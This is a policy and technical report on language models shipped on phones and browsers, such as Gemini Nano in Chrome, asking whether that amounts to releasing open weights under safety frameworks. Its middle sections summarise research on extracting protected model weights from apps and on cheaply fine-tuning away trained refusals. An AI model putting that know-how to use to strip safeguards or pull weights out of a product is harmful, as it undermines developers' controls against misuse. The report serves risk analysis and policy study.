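# AI models shipped on devices: whether developers and regulators treat them as open-weight releases

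## How language models end up on phones, browsers and laptops

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Most people know language models through services like ChatGPT, which run them in a company's data center and send only the answers to users. Since about 2024, companies have also been putting smaller models on people's own devices. Google's Chrome browser downloads one to desktop computers, and recent iPhones, Macs and high-end Android phones include one in the operating system. These models can summarize web pages, rewrite sentences, take dictation and warn about scams without an internet connection.

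Running a model on the device gives users privacy and quick answers but takes up some disk space. It also gives each user a copy of the model, which the company can't supervise the way it supervises one on its own servers.

### What is in the file

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. A typical model has billions of them, and they hold everything it has learned about language, facts and skills. To run the model, software loads the weights into memory, splits the user's text into fragments called tokens, and uses a long series of multiplications to score each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

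Anyone who has a model's weights can use the model with the right software, which is easy to get. For example, LiteRT-LM, the engine that runs Google's small model Gemini Nano inside Chrome, is open source. Two Google engineers, Chen and Iyengar (2025), list Android, Windows, macOS, Linux and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, among its supported platforms in *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*.

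Weights can also change after the first round of training through fine-tuning, which means training a model a little further on a narrower set of examples so that it gets better at one job or behaves differently. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on that adjusts their effect. Chrome's features share one copy of Gemini Nano, and the proofreading tool downloads its own LoRA add-on, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Developers also fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune a model to comply with them. Fine-tuning models this small doesn't necessarily take a data center. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) covers fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on a phone.

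Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which usually makes the small model more capable than training on ordinary text alone would. Apple's current models are probably an example. Apple announced them in June 2026 as "custom-built in collaboration with Google," and the education company DeepLearning.AI reports in *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* that they were "distilled from unspecified Google Gemini models."

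Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers commonly train with 16 bits per weight and then round to 8 or 4, and at 4 bits a stored weight has only 16 possible values. Some accuracy goes missing in the rounding. Apple's remedy is quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the model learns to cope with it. The arithmetic of file size is simple, since a byte is 8 bits:

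size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with four billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs about 2 GB (4,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000 bytes). At 16 bits each, it would need 8 GB, which is all the working memory many phones have.

Model packages are somewhat bigger than the formula suggests. MNN-Pocket-0.3B, a phone model, has about 300 million parameters, so its weights should take around 0.15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains that the package on the device also holds the tokenizer (the table that splits text into tokens), a description of the computation and some settings.

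Working memory limits the size of the language models a phone can run. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI chips, puts the limit for flagship phones at roughly 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each. According to the review, language models became practical on phones more because small models improved than because chips did. Parameter count is only a loose guide to ability. In one result the review cites, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta outperformed the 8-billion version once researchers let it search through many candidate answers.

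Apple has also found a way around the memory limit. AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of its two on-device models, has 20 billion parameters. The device keeps them all in flash storage, where photos and apps are also kept, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion it needs for each prompt into working memory. Apple's announcement doesn't give a bit width. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 10 GB of storage and use between 0.5 and 2 GB of memory at a time. The storage estimate is at least consistent with Christoffel (2026), *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, which reports that newer iPhones need up to 14 GB for Apple's AI features, up from 8 GB.

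### Hosted, published, or shipped in a product

A company that has trained a model can host it, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting people use the model over the internet. Or it can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Google does this with its Gemma 4 family, under the Apache license, which lets people modify the models and pass them on. A device-shipped model shares features with both kinds, because its weights are on the user's own phone or computer as part of a product, but the company has not necessarily licensed anyone to use them outside that product.

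The same model family can reach the public in more than one of these ways. Google offers Gemma 4 as a free download and used it to build Gemini Nano 4, the newest version of its phone model. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* matches the "Fast" version to Gemma 4 E2B and the "Full" version to the larger E4B.

A single app feature can also use both on-device and hosted models. Firebase AI Logic, a Google tool for Android developers, runs a request on Gemini Nano if the phone has it and on a hosted Gemini model if it doesn't, according to *Gemini Nano on Android*, a developer conference talk by two Google staff members (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026). Users may not know which model answered.

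### Routes onto the device

The browser has the widest reach. When a website or a Chrome feature first requests Gemini Nano, Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the computer's speed, then downloads a version with about 4 billion parameters, one with about 2 billion or, if the computer falls short, nothing. Some computers without a strong enough graphics chip can run the model on the main processor instead, which Google (2024) says requires at least 16 GB of memory and four processor cores. Kerns (2026) reports in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* that the installed models take up about 4 GB, but Chrome won't start the download without about 20 GB free. Google has not said how many bits per weight the 4 GB figure reflects.

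Many users learned in spring 2026 that Chrome had put a language model on their computers, when they noticed a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin. Some took it for spyware. According to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google replied that the model had been in Chrome since 2024 and that users could now switch it off in the settings. Deleting the file by hand doesn't stop Chrome from downloading it again.

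Chen and Iyengar put the combined reach of Chrome, Chromebooks and the Pixel Watch at hundreds of millions of devices in September 2025, with Chrome the largest deployment of Gemini Nano. The audience has probably grown since. From Chrome 148, any website can send the model free-form prompts through a stable browser feature, and Google (2026) has added a 197-million-parameter Gemma model that can handle tasks like summarizing on a broader range of devices. By the formula, the Gemma model would need only about 0.1 GB at 4 bits.

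Language models usually reach phones through a service in the operating system. On Android this is AICore, which Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* defines as a system service that runs models on the device. Apps send it prompts and get text back without handling the weights, and they all share one copy of the model. Gaymond put the total size of the models Google ships this way at three to four gigabytes. By April 2026, Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices, according to McCullough (2026) in *Gemma 4*. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* that in late August Google listed only seven phones that supported the newest generation, Gemini Nano 4, all of them Pixel 11 models or Samsung foldables.

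Apple does much the same with its own models. Simon (2026) writes in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that any script can call the model with a one-line command on a Mac that supports Apple's AI features.

An app can also include its own model, but few developers will want to. Gaymond estimated that the smallest useful models take about one gigabyte, and said only an "absolutely killer feature" would justify asking users for that much space. For developers who want to include one, Google released a version of Gemma 4 E2B in July 2026 that runs on the AI processor in its Pixel phones (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*). The package is 3.11 GB, according to Stegmüller's *Lokales KI-Modell*, and is only for the Pixel 10 series. Two billion parameters at 4 bits would need only 1 GB, so the package must store some weights more precisely, contain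 more weights than "2B" suggests, or include a lot besides weights. Google's AI Edge Gallery, an app that demonstrates models running on phones, can use either custom models like this one or the shared model in AICore.

An app that includes a copy of Gemma only redistributes weights that people could already download, but a developer who bundles a private model is distributing weights that nobody outside the company had before.

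Robots are the least common case so far. Running the model on a robot's onboard computer lets the robot keep working when its connection drops. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device in June 2025. The model turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements for a two-armed robot, without a network connection. The company gave no parameter count in the announcement and offered the model only to selected testers, so its reach was far smaller than Chrome's. Those testers could fine-tune the model with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task.

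### What the company gives up

Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, which gives the provider most of its control. The provider can look for signs of misuse, ban the accounts responsible, and change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users too much. The provider loses most of these powers when the model runs on the user's own machine.

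| What the provider may want to do | Hosted model | Device-shipped model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use for signs of misuse | Yes, if it designs the service that way | No, when prompts stay on the device | No |
| Ban an abusive user | Yes | Generally no; local use need not involve an account | No |
| Filter prompts and answers with separate software | Yes | Only inside the product | Only if the person running the model agrees |
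| Fix or replace the model | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, for copies still in the product and online | It can publish a new version, but old copies remain |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only the product's own copies | No |

A developer that hosts a model doesn't necessarily monitor how people use it. Apple runs its larger models on its Private Cloud Compute system and says that nobody, including Apple, can access the user data there. Apple has given up that monitoring, but it can still change or withdraw the models at any time.

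The maker of a device-shipped model keeps some control over it after installation, whereas a publisher of open weights cannot update or delete copies that people have already downloaded. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano when the browser starts, downloads any new version in full, and switches to it while the browser is running. It deletes the model when disk space runs low, when an employer's policy turns the feature off, or when the computer has failed to meet the eligibility rules for 30 days.

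But those powers apply only within the product. Extraction means copying the weights out to run elsewhere, as people have already done with Gemini Nano. An extracted copy gets no updates, isn't affected by the product's deletion rules, and lacks any filter in the surrounding software. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them.

Google's AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers after processing them, and Google's documentation makes app developers "solely responsible" for the safety of the software that calls the model.

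All of this is relevant to the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other developers have published, which link what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. The developer tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If a model reaches a level of ability that the framework specifies, called a capability threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit misuse of a model that is already available, and they include most of the controls in the table. Security safeguards protect the weights from theft or tampering, a requirement that fits poorly when the company itself has copied the weights onto millions of laptops.

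Does putting a model inside a product count as releasing its weights in practice, under these frameworks, and in law? If so, how much does that matter when anyone can already download a similar small model such as Gemma 4? And how capable must a model be before its developer should keep it off people's devices?

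## When weights shipped in a product amount to released weights

Chrome can put the Gemini Nano weights on the disk of anyone with a suitable laptop, even though Google has never published them the way it publishes Gemma 4's. Whether that counts as a release depends on the definition, since people use "release" for several things that usually happen together but don't have to.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. A developer releases a component, such as the weights, by making it available, but people have access only if they also have the hardware, money and skill to use it. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but the paper calculates that running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not counting the servers. By contrast, Google offers Gemini Nano only as part of other products,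 but it runs on an ordinary laptop.

### Six properties of a release

An ordinary open-weight release has six properties, and a model inside a product may have only some of them:

- Anyone can obtain the weights, and the developer doesn't choose who.
- People can run the weights outside the product.
- People can modify the weights, for instance by fine-tuning.
- A licence lets people share the weights and build on them.
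- The developer documents the model well enough for strangers to rely on it.
- The developer cannot recall copies.

| Property | Openly licensed model (Gemma 4) | Chrome's model file (Gemini Nano) | Encrypted model on a phone | Robot model for selected testers | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can obtain the weights | Yes | Yes, with a computer that qualifies | Only by beating the protection | No | No |
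| Run them outside the product | Yes | Yes; people did so in 2024 | Only after extraction | Unclear | No |
| Modify them | Yes | Probably, with some conversion work | Only after extraction | Yes, testers can fine-tune | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Lawfully share them | Yes | Doubtful; the posted copies came with no licence from Google | Doubtful | Probably not | No |
| Rely on documentation | Yes | Only for use through Chrome | Only for use through the phone's features | Testers only | Only for use through the service |
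| Developer cannot recall copies | True | True of copies outside Chrome | True once someone extracts it | Partly; Google knows who the testers are | False |

Google gave the weights of the robot model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, only to testers it had picked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* treats deployment as a continuum from fully closed to fully open, with staged release and customer identity checks among the options in between. A tester could still leak the robot model, and Google could not undo the leak, but it would have far fewer possible sources to investigate than if the model in Chrome leaked.

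### The copies of Gemini Nano

In mid-2024 Google was testing Gemini Nano in Chrome Canary, the browser's early test version. In *Chrome Prompt Playground*, Willison (2024) described turning on the experiment, waiting for a download of about 1.7 GB and building a small page for sending prompts to the model.

At about the same time, people were copying the file to Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open-weight models. The user wave-on-discord posted a 1.78 GB weights file in *gemini-nano*, along with the small configuration files that came with it. Another user, oongaboongahacker, posted a weights file of the same size in *Gemini-Nano*.

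A third page, *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, identified the format as TFLite, which Google designed for running models on small devices. Nobody had to break any encryption, and the uploader included a diagram of the model's structure and a way to run it in MediaPipe, a free Google toolkit. Under "License," the uploader disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's policy on acceptable use of generative AI.

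These copies could answer prompts on an ordinary computer, which is enough for someone who only wants text. They were less useful for building a product, because TFLite files are meant for running a model and not for training it further, and the copies came without Google's support or any promise of updates. Interest seems to have been modest. By November 2024 the wave-on-discord copy had 102 likes, and the other 1.78 GB copy later had 19, but likes are a poor guide to downloads, and Hugging Face kept no download count for the third page.

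The oongaboongahacker page was also still public nine months after the upload. SanFengLee added six files to a newer repository, *gemini-nano-from-chrome*, apparently in January 2026. Running such files may have become easier since September 2025, when Chen and Iyengar announced that outside developers could use LiteRT-LM directly.

The dispute over Chrome's weights.bin in spring 2026 was about consent. On 23 April, Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who writes about privacy, set up a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated test of websites. Nobody touched the keyboard or mouse in that profile. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, he used the operating system's log of file changes to show that Chrome created a folder for the model the next day and finished installing 4 GB of weights there 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. He argued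 that this broke the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device.

Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed that the file was on the reporter's own Mac and that Chrome never asks before downloading it. Google pointed to an off switch it had been rolling out since February, but two days later Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that many users still didn't have it. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, from the security company TrendAI, warned that any website with an ordinary secure connection can run the installed model, with no consent prompt, no sign to the user and no limit on how often.

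Hanff's log shows that Chrome can deliver the weights to someone who has neither asked for them nor agreed to keep them confidential. This is relevant to whether Google had in effect published its weights, although Hanff and Google were not arguing about that.

### The argument for treating shipping as release

The case for treating a device-shipped model like an open-weight one has four premises:

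1. Someone who controls a device can eventually get the weights off it.
2. One successful copy is enough, because its owner can pass it to everyone else.
3. Whoever has the weights can cheaply train the safeguards away.
4. The developer cannot recall the copies.

If all four premises are true, a developer should judge a model it plans to ship as if it were publishing the weights. Chrome's file in 2024 easily satisfied the first premise. The evidence is more mixed for models that developers try to protect.

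### Getting protected weights off a device

The best evidence comes from studies of mobile apps, most of which predate language models on phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the device. In 41% of those, the developer had left the model unprotected. The rest used encryption, but the researchers still recovered models from 66% of them. They deliberately used simple tools to imitate a knowledgeable attacker without exceptional skill.

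Encryption often fails because an app has to decrypt a model before using it. The readable weights are then in the device's memory, which the phone's owner can inspect. Sun and colleagues found that a few developers had encrypted their models several times, but those models also appeared in memory in readable form.

Later, larger studies found similar results. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of more than 200,000 Android apps in which searching the app packages was enough to obtain 48.81% of models. It also describes DeMistify, an automated tool that got models working outside their apps for 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. This is close to what "run them outside the product" means in practice.

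More elaborate attacks have worked less reliably. *SoK*, the study of 200,000 apps by Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), also tried to repeat published attacks. Of the 25 attacks it lists, 15 had no public code, and the researchers reproduced eight. The failures were mostly attacks that infer a model indirectly, for instance from a chip's power use or timing. Three of the attacks on app files had public code, and all three worked.

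Another survey, *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes a related distinction between reaching a model and recovering it. Anyone can reach the files on their own phone, but a developer's custom encryption or unusual file format may prevent them from assembling a complete, working copy. The survey still rates attacks on stored model files among the more practical, because attackers can work on their own devices for as long as they like.

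These figures don't apply directly to language models. The models that Sun and colleagues recovered mostly did jobs like recognizing faces and reading bank cards, and their developers probably spent less on protecting them than Apple or Google could. But language models have the same basic weakness, because their weights have to be readable in memory while they generate text unless the hardware provides special protection.

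Protected hardware is meant to close that gap. Many phone chips have a secure area, such as Arm's TrustZone, that the ordinary operating system cannot read. This separation matters because attackers have many possible ways into the operating system. *FlexServe* (2026) counts 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which Android uses.

Secure areas were designed for small jobs like checking fingerprints, so running a language model in one is hard. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without special engineering, an 8-billion-parameter model took 11.6 seconds to load, and then 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt because it could not use the AI chip. The paper's own design loads the weights in the order the calculation needs them and lets the secure area borrow the AI chip. Compared with an unprotected version, the first word took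 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear, depending on the model and task, and the rest of the text came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly, which is tolerable for many products.

Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to protect on-device language models with TrustZone, and they built it on a hobbyist circuit board. They exclude attackers who physically tamper with the memory or infer secrets from side effects like timing, though a device's owner could try either.

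A cheaper approach keeps only part of the work in the secure area and disguises the weights before sending the rest to the ordinary chip. Suppose W is a block of weights, X is the data coming in, and the model needs the product XW. The secure area picks a secret shuffle Π and a secret scaling D, and hands over only the disguised weights:

W′ = WΠD

The ordinary chip calculates XW′ without ever having access to W. The secure area then undoes the scaling and the shuffle, which takes very little computation, to get XW.

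Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that several well-known schemes for disguising on-device weights share a weakness. The disguised weights keep enough of their original pattern that an attacker can match them against the public model the private one was built from and produce a substitute that performs about as well. Their improved scheme withstood the same attack, but they did not test it against an attack designed for it. They tested only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

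The weakness depends on a public parent model, so it matters more for some products than others. Gemini Nano 4's parent, Gemma 4, is public. A model that a company trained from scratch and kept private would be harder to match.

Attackers can also copy almost any model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This works against hosted models too, so it is not specific to shipped ones.

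A device's owner can eventually get the weights if they are stored as plain files, and usually can if they are encrypted in software, but this is unproven for a model that stays entirely inside protected hardware. A developer that relies on hardware protection can reasonably argue that it hasn't released the weights yet, but it needs to show that the hardware protects them from the device's owner as well as from malicious apps.

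### One copy is enough

Every user of a given version gets the same weights, so an attacker needs to extract them only once. Among the encrypted app models that Sun and colleagues extracted, 18 distinct models were used in 347 apps, because developers buy the same models from the same suppliers.

The numbers get uncomfortable quickly at the scale of a browser. If each of *n* users has a small, independent chance *p* of extracting and posting the weights, the chance that at least one does is:

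1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a model ships to 100 million users, fewer than the hundreds of millions of devices that Google's engineers claimed in 2025. If each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of extracting the weights, about ten copies would leak on average, and the chance that none does is around 1 in 22,000. Even at one in a billion, the chance of a leak is nearly 10%. These figures assume that attempts are independent. Real ones aren't, since a protection tends either to have a flaw that many people can exploit or to have none that anyone has found. Still, the protection has to withstand the most capable user. The robot model went to a small group that Google had picked.

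For shipped weights to amount to released weights, someone with a copy must also be willing to share it. A criminal group or an intelligence agency might keep its copy private, which would limit how many people could misuse the weights but would hardly reassure the developer. Hobbyists shared Gemini Nano's weights almost as soon as the test version of Chrome included them.

### Removing the safeguards

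Since 2023, researchers have cheaply removed the refusals that developers train into models. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, cites a team that removed them from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another team that spent less than $200 on the 70-billion-parameter version, and a third that needed about 100 training examples.

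The cost should be lower for a model small enough to run on a phone. If it scales with the number of parameters, $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model implies about $11 for a 4-billion-parameter one, at 2023 prices. Less data is needed now, too. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites a technique that removes refusals using one unlabelled prompt and leaves the model's other abilities intact. The UK AI Security Institute reports that even training methods designed to resist tampering can fail within minutes.

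People are already sharing modified versions of models small enough to run on phones. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined such versions of two open-weight models on Hugging Face, nine in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family. Some of the people who modified them had deliberately removed the refusals or trained on harmful data. The researchers chose well-documented models, so their sample can't show how common these practices are.

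*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that keeping weights private is the wrong goal, because many companies also sell fine-tuning on hosted models. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, for under $0.20. That is far less than the $200 figures for open weights, so cost alone doesn't justify more worry about weights that have left the company.

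A better reason to treat shipped weights as released is that the provider can't inspect what someone does with them on a laptop. By June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service seemed to have at least partly fixed the problem of fine-tuning weakening a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on two ordinary, harmless datasets, for $17.42 and $37.95. Harmfulness scores fell for the hosted model, while the open models showed a very different trend. The service's log also listed a safety check. A harmless dataset is an easier test than a deliberate attack, but the example shows that a company can inspect fine-tuning on its own servers.

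A model taken from a product poses one more obstacle, since its file may not be ready for training, but this looks surmountable. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool that converted 92.6% of 244 TFLite models from real products back into a form that researchers could analyse in detail, though these were not language models of Gemini Nano's size. In another project, researchers inserted hidden behaviour into the models in 54 of 116 Android apps without the original training data. Quantization doesn't rule out further training either, because some forms of LoRA are made for quantized models.

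An extracted copy of Gemini Nano may well work worse than the original, because it lacks the add-ons that tune the model for proofreading and other jobs, and conversion can reduce accuracy. These losses would matter less to someone trying to misuse the model than to a competitor building a rival product, because some of the missing parts are safeguards. Hanff's log shows that Chrome also installed four smaller models, which he identifies as ones that check text for safety and route prompts. A copy of the weights file alone doesn't include them.

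### Copies that nobody can take back

NTIA concluded in 2024 that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed," and the same is true of a file that a stranger has copied out of a browser. Google could ask Hugging Face to take the pages down, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads of a published model can slow its spread. The institute also notes that a developer can make a model obsolete sooner by offering a better replacement, and updates have a similar effect. The copies from 2024 were 1.78 GB and the current model takes up about 4 GB, so someone who wants Google's best small model has little reason to look for the old one.

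But an old copy is still as capable after an update, even if it is less attractive. If the 2024 model could do something dangerous, the copies on Hugging Face still can. Updates can also be slow. The model that Chrome installed for Hanff in April 2026 had the version number 2025.8.8.1141. If that number starts with a date, the model was more than eight months old.

Licences mainly deter legitimate users. A company with lawyers won't build a product on weights that a stranger copied from Chrome and posted without Google's permission, and a university might hesitate to publish research on them. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud or a cyberattack, who is already prepared to break more serious laws.

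### Which properties matter for risk and which for openness

The risk of misuse depends mainly on whether people can obtain the weights, run them elsewhere and modify them, and on whether the developer can recall copies. Licensing hardly affects that risk, and documentation raises it only a little, by making the model easier for less skilled people to use. By this standard, Google in effect released Gemini Nano in 2024, when copies appeared on Hugging Face, even though it had never announced a release.

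Whether a model is open depends much more on its licence and documentation than on whether the weights are on a user's device. EU law, for instance, sets its own conditions for calling a model open-source, and putting a file on someone's disk doesn't meet them. Open-weight models let small companies build products without asking permission, and let outside researchers check the developer's claims. Chrome's model exposes the public to most of the risk of an open-weight release but offers little of either benefit, because people can't be sure they may reuse the weights and can't count on the file staying the same.

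The UK AI Security Institute calls it crucial to measure what an open-weight model can do after hostile fine-tuning. The test is needed because strangers will have the weights, so developers should also run it before shipping a model in an unencrypted browser file, whatever the model's licence says.

It is harder to judge whether an encrypted model on a phone amounts to released weights. The answer depends on how long the encryption holds and how far the model is ahead of anything people can download. Even encryption that holds for a year protects very little if an equally capable open-weight model comes out next month.

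## What developers' safety frameworks say about weights that leave the company

Safety frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set out how capable a model can become before it needs stricter safeguards. None of them mentions models that run on customers' own devices, so outsiders have to work out how the rules apply to a model like Gemini Nano from clauses about hosted models and published weights. The omission doesn't show that any of the companies judged such models harmless or made any decision about them.

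METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks, including Meta and Microsoft, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later.

The companies revise these documents often. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version of the year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. By contrast, Samsung wrote its undated *AI Safety Framework* specifically for on-device AI.

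| | Google 3.1 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic 3.4 | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which releases trigger an assessment? | The first external deployment of a new frontier model; later versions if they are materially more capable | Every frontier model going outside the company; major changes in how people get a model; distilled models that are unexpectedly capable | All publicly deployed models, in a report every three to six months; an extra analysis for a much more capable one | Every AI model |
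| What does the company require at a threshold? | Deployment safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable, plus one of three security conditions | Safeguards against misuse and security controls before deployment; at the top level, safeguards during development too | Its current protections or better, and published reasoning about the risk | It has no thresholds |
| Is there a clause on publishing weights? | Yes, as one way to meet the security condition | Yes, as a reason to reassess and to test with fine-tuning | No | No |
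| Is there any mention of on-device use or customers' hardware? | No | No | No | Yes, throughout |

### Google's rules, step by step

Google's commitments apply to "frontier AI models," which its glossary defines partly as models whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models." Gemini Nano is far too small to come close to Google's hosted models. On a natural reading, it isn't a frontier model, and most of the commitments don't cover it.

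But Google's thresholds, called critical capability levels, describe what a model can help someone do. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale." Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. For both kinds of level, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a level even if people can already download equally capable ones.

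Each new flagship raises the frontier, but the capability levels stay the same until Google rewrites them. A phone model might one day reach a capability level that only a flagship could reach a few years earlier, and Google could still class it as below the frontier.

Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, Google carries out a critical capability assessment, which tests how close the model comes to each critical capability level. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable, and capable enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google decides this with a quicker check of the version's provenance, size, benchmark scores and input types, which it "may also apply" to non-frontier models.

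Google can check an AI model that runs on phones, but it hasn't promised to, and its framework doesn't require it to publish the result. The quicker check could also underestimate the risk, because it relies partly on the model's size.

The rule for later versions also considers only what the model can do, not how people get it. If Google tests a hosted model, finds that it reaches no level, and puts the same model on phones a year later, the rule doesn't require a new assessment, even though strangers can now fine-tune the model. Google does have to review external deployments of models that have already reached a level, so this gap matters mainly for models that seemed safely below one.

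The glossary of Google's framework defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google." This plainly includes installing a model on an outside user's laptop as well as giving that user access to a hosted model, and the framework has one set of rules for both.

Google can skip the assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. It can do this even for a model that has reached a capability level, though for a critical level it still needs a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the risk is under control. The glossary defines a low-risk deployment as small, private and restricted to particular groups. The definition doesn't depend on whether testers get a login or a copy of the weights, so the exception could cover a release like Gemini Robotics On-Device,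 whose testers had the weights.

### Three ways to meet Google's security condition

When a model reaches one of the misuse levels, Google requires two things before an external deployment. Deployment safeguards have to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and the weights have to meet a security condition. Any one of these is enough for the security condition:

- The weights have the level of security that Google recommends for that capability.
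- Google judges the security adequate for another reason, for instance because it matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities.
- Google judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

The recommended levels come from RAND, a US research institute that in 2024 proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop organized criminal groups and malicious insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the best state hacking agencies, and level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. Google adopts RAND's goals without committing to the specific measures RAND lists.

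Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for all three of its misuse levels, which cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Google's examples include background checks for staff, round-the-clock incident response and sandboxes for untrusted data. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

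All of this concerns protecting weights on Google's own systems, and the reasoning behind the levels depends on that. Google argues that level 2+ is enough for a model that helps people make biological weapons because the people it would help most, those with few resources, are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. This reasoning makes sense for a data center but not for a browser download, which would put the weights on those people's own computers. Whether any consumer device could meet the recommended level is a separate hardware question.

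A shipped model can pass the comparison with other models much more easily. If an equally capable model is free to download, that model's weights have no protection, so even Chrome's unencrypted file is no less protected.

The clause on open release fits shipped models badly because they bring few of the benefits of openness. If Google applied the clause strictly, it would find a dangerous shipped model harder to justify than the same model published openly. It might instead count the benefits of the product, such as privacy and offline use. The wording doesn't clearly allow that, but Google itself would interpret it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the framework more broadly for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

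A phone model would probably reach a tracked level before any other. A future phone model might, for example, give people with modest resources enough help to create a material risk of a serious but not catastrophic chemical attack. Google recommends no security level for the CBRN tracked level, so it would have to find the security adequate on other grounds or decide in favour of open release. It would also have to assess the deployment safeguards. Google treats small, private deployments as less risky than large, public ones, so the size of the audience would count against the model, while the availability of similar models with weaker safeguards would count in its favour. Google would not need a safety case, which it requires only at critical levels. An internal body would have to decide whether to put the model on perhaps a hundred million phones, and the framework gives no guidance on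 how to account for the decision being irreversible.

### OpenAI's clause on releasing weights

OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering shipped models. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. One example it gives is a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features," if the change makes earlier reports out of date. Shipping a hosted model inside an app would be hard to distinguish from such a change, even if OpenAI didn't consider the weights "released," because the listed items are only examples.

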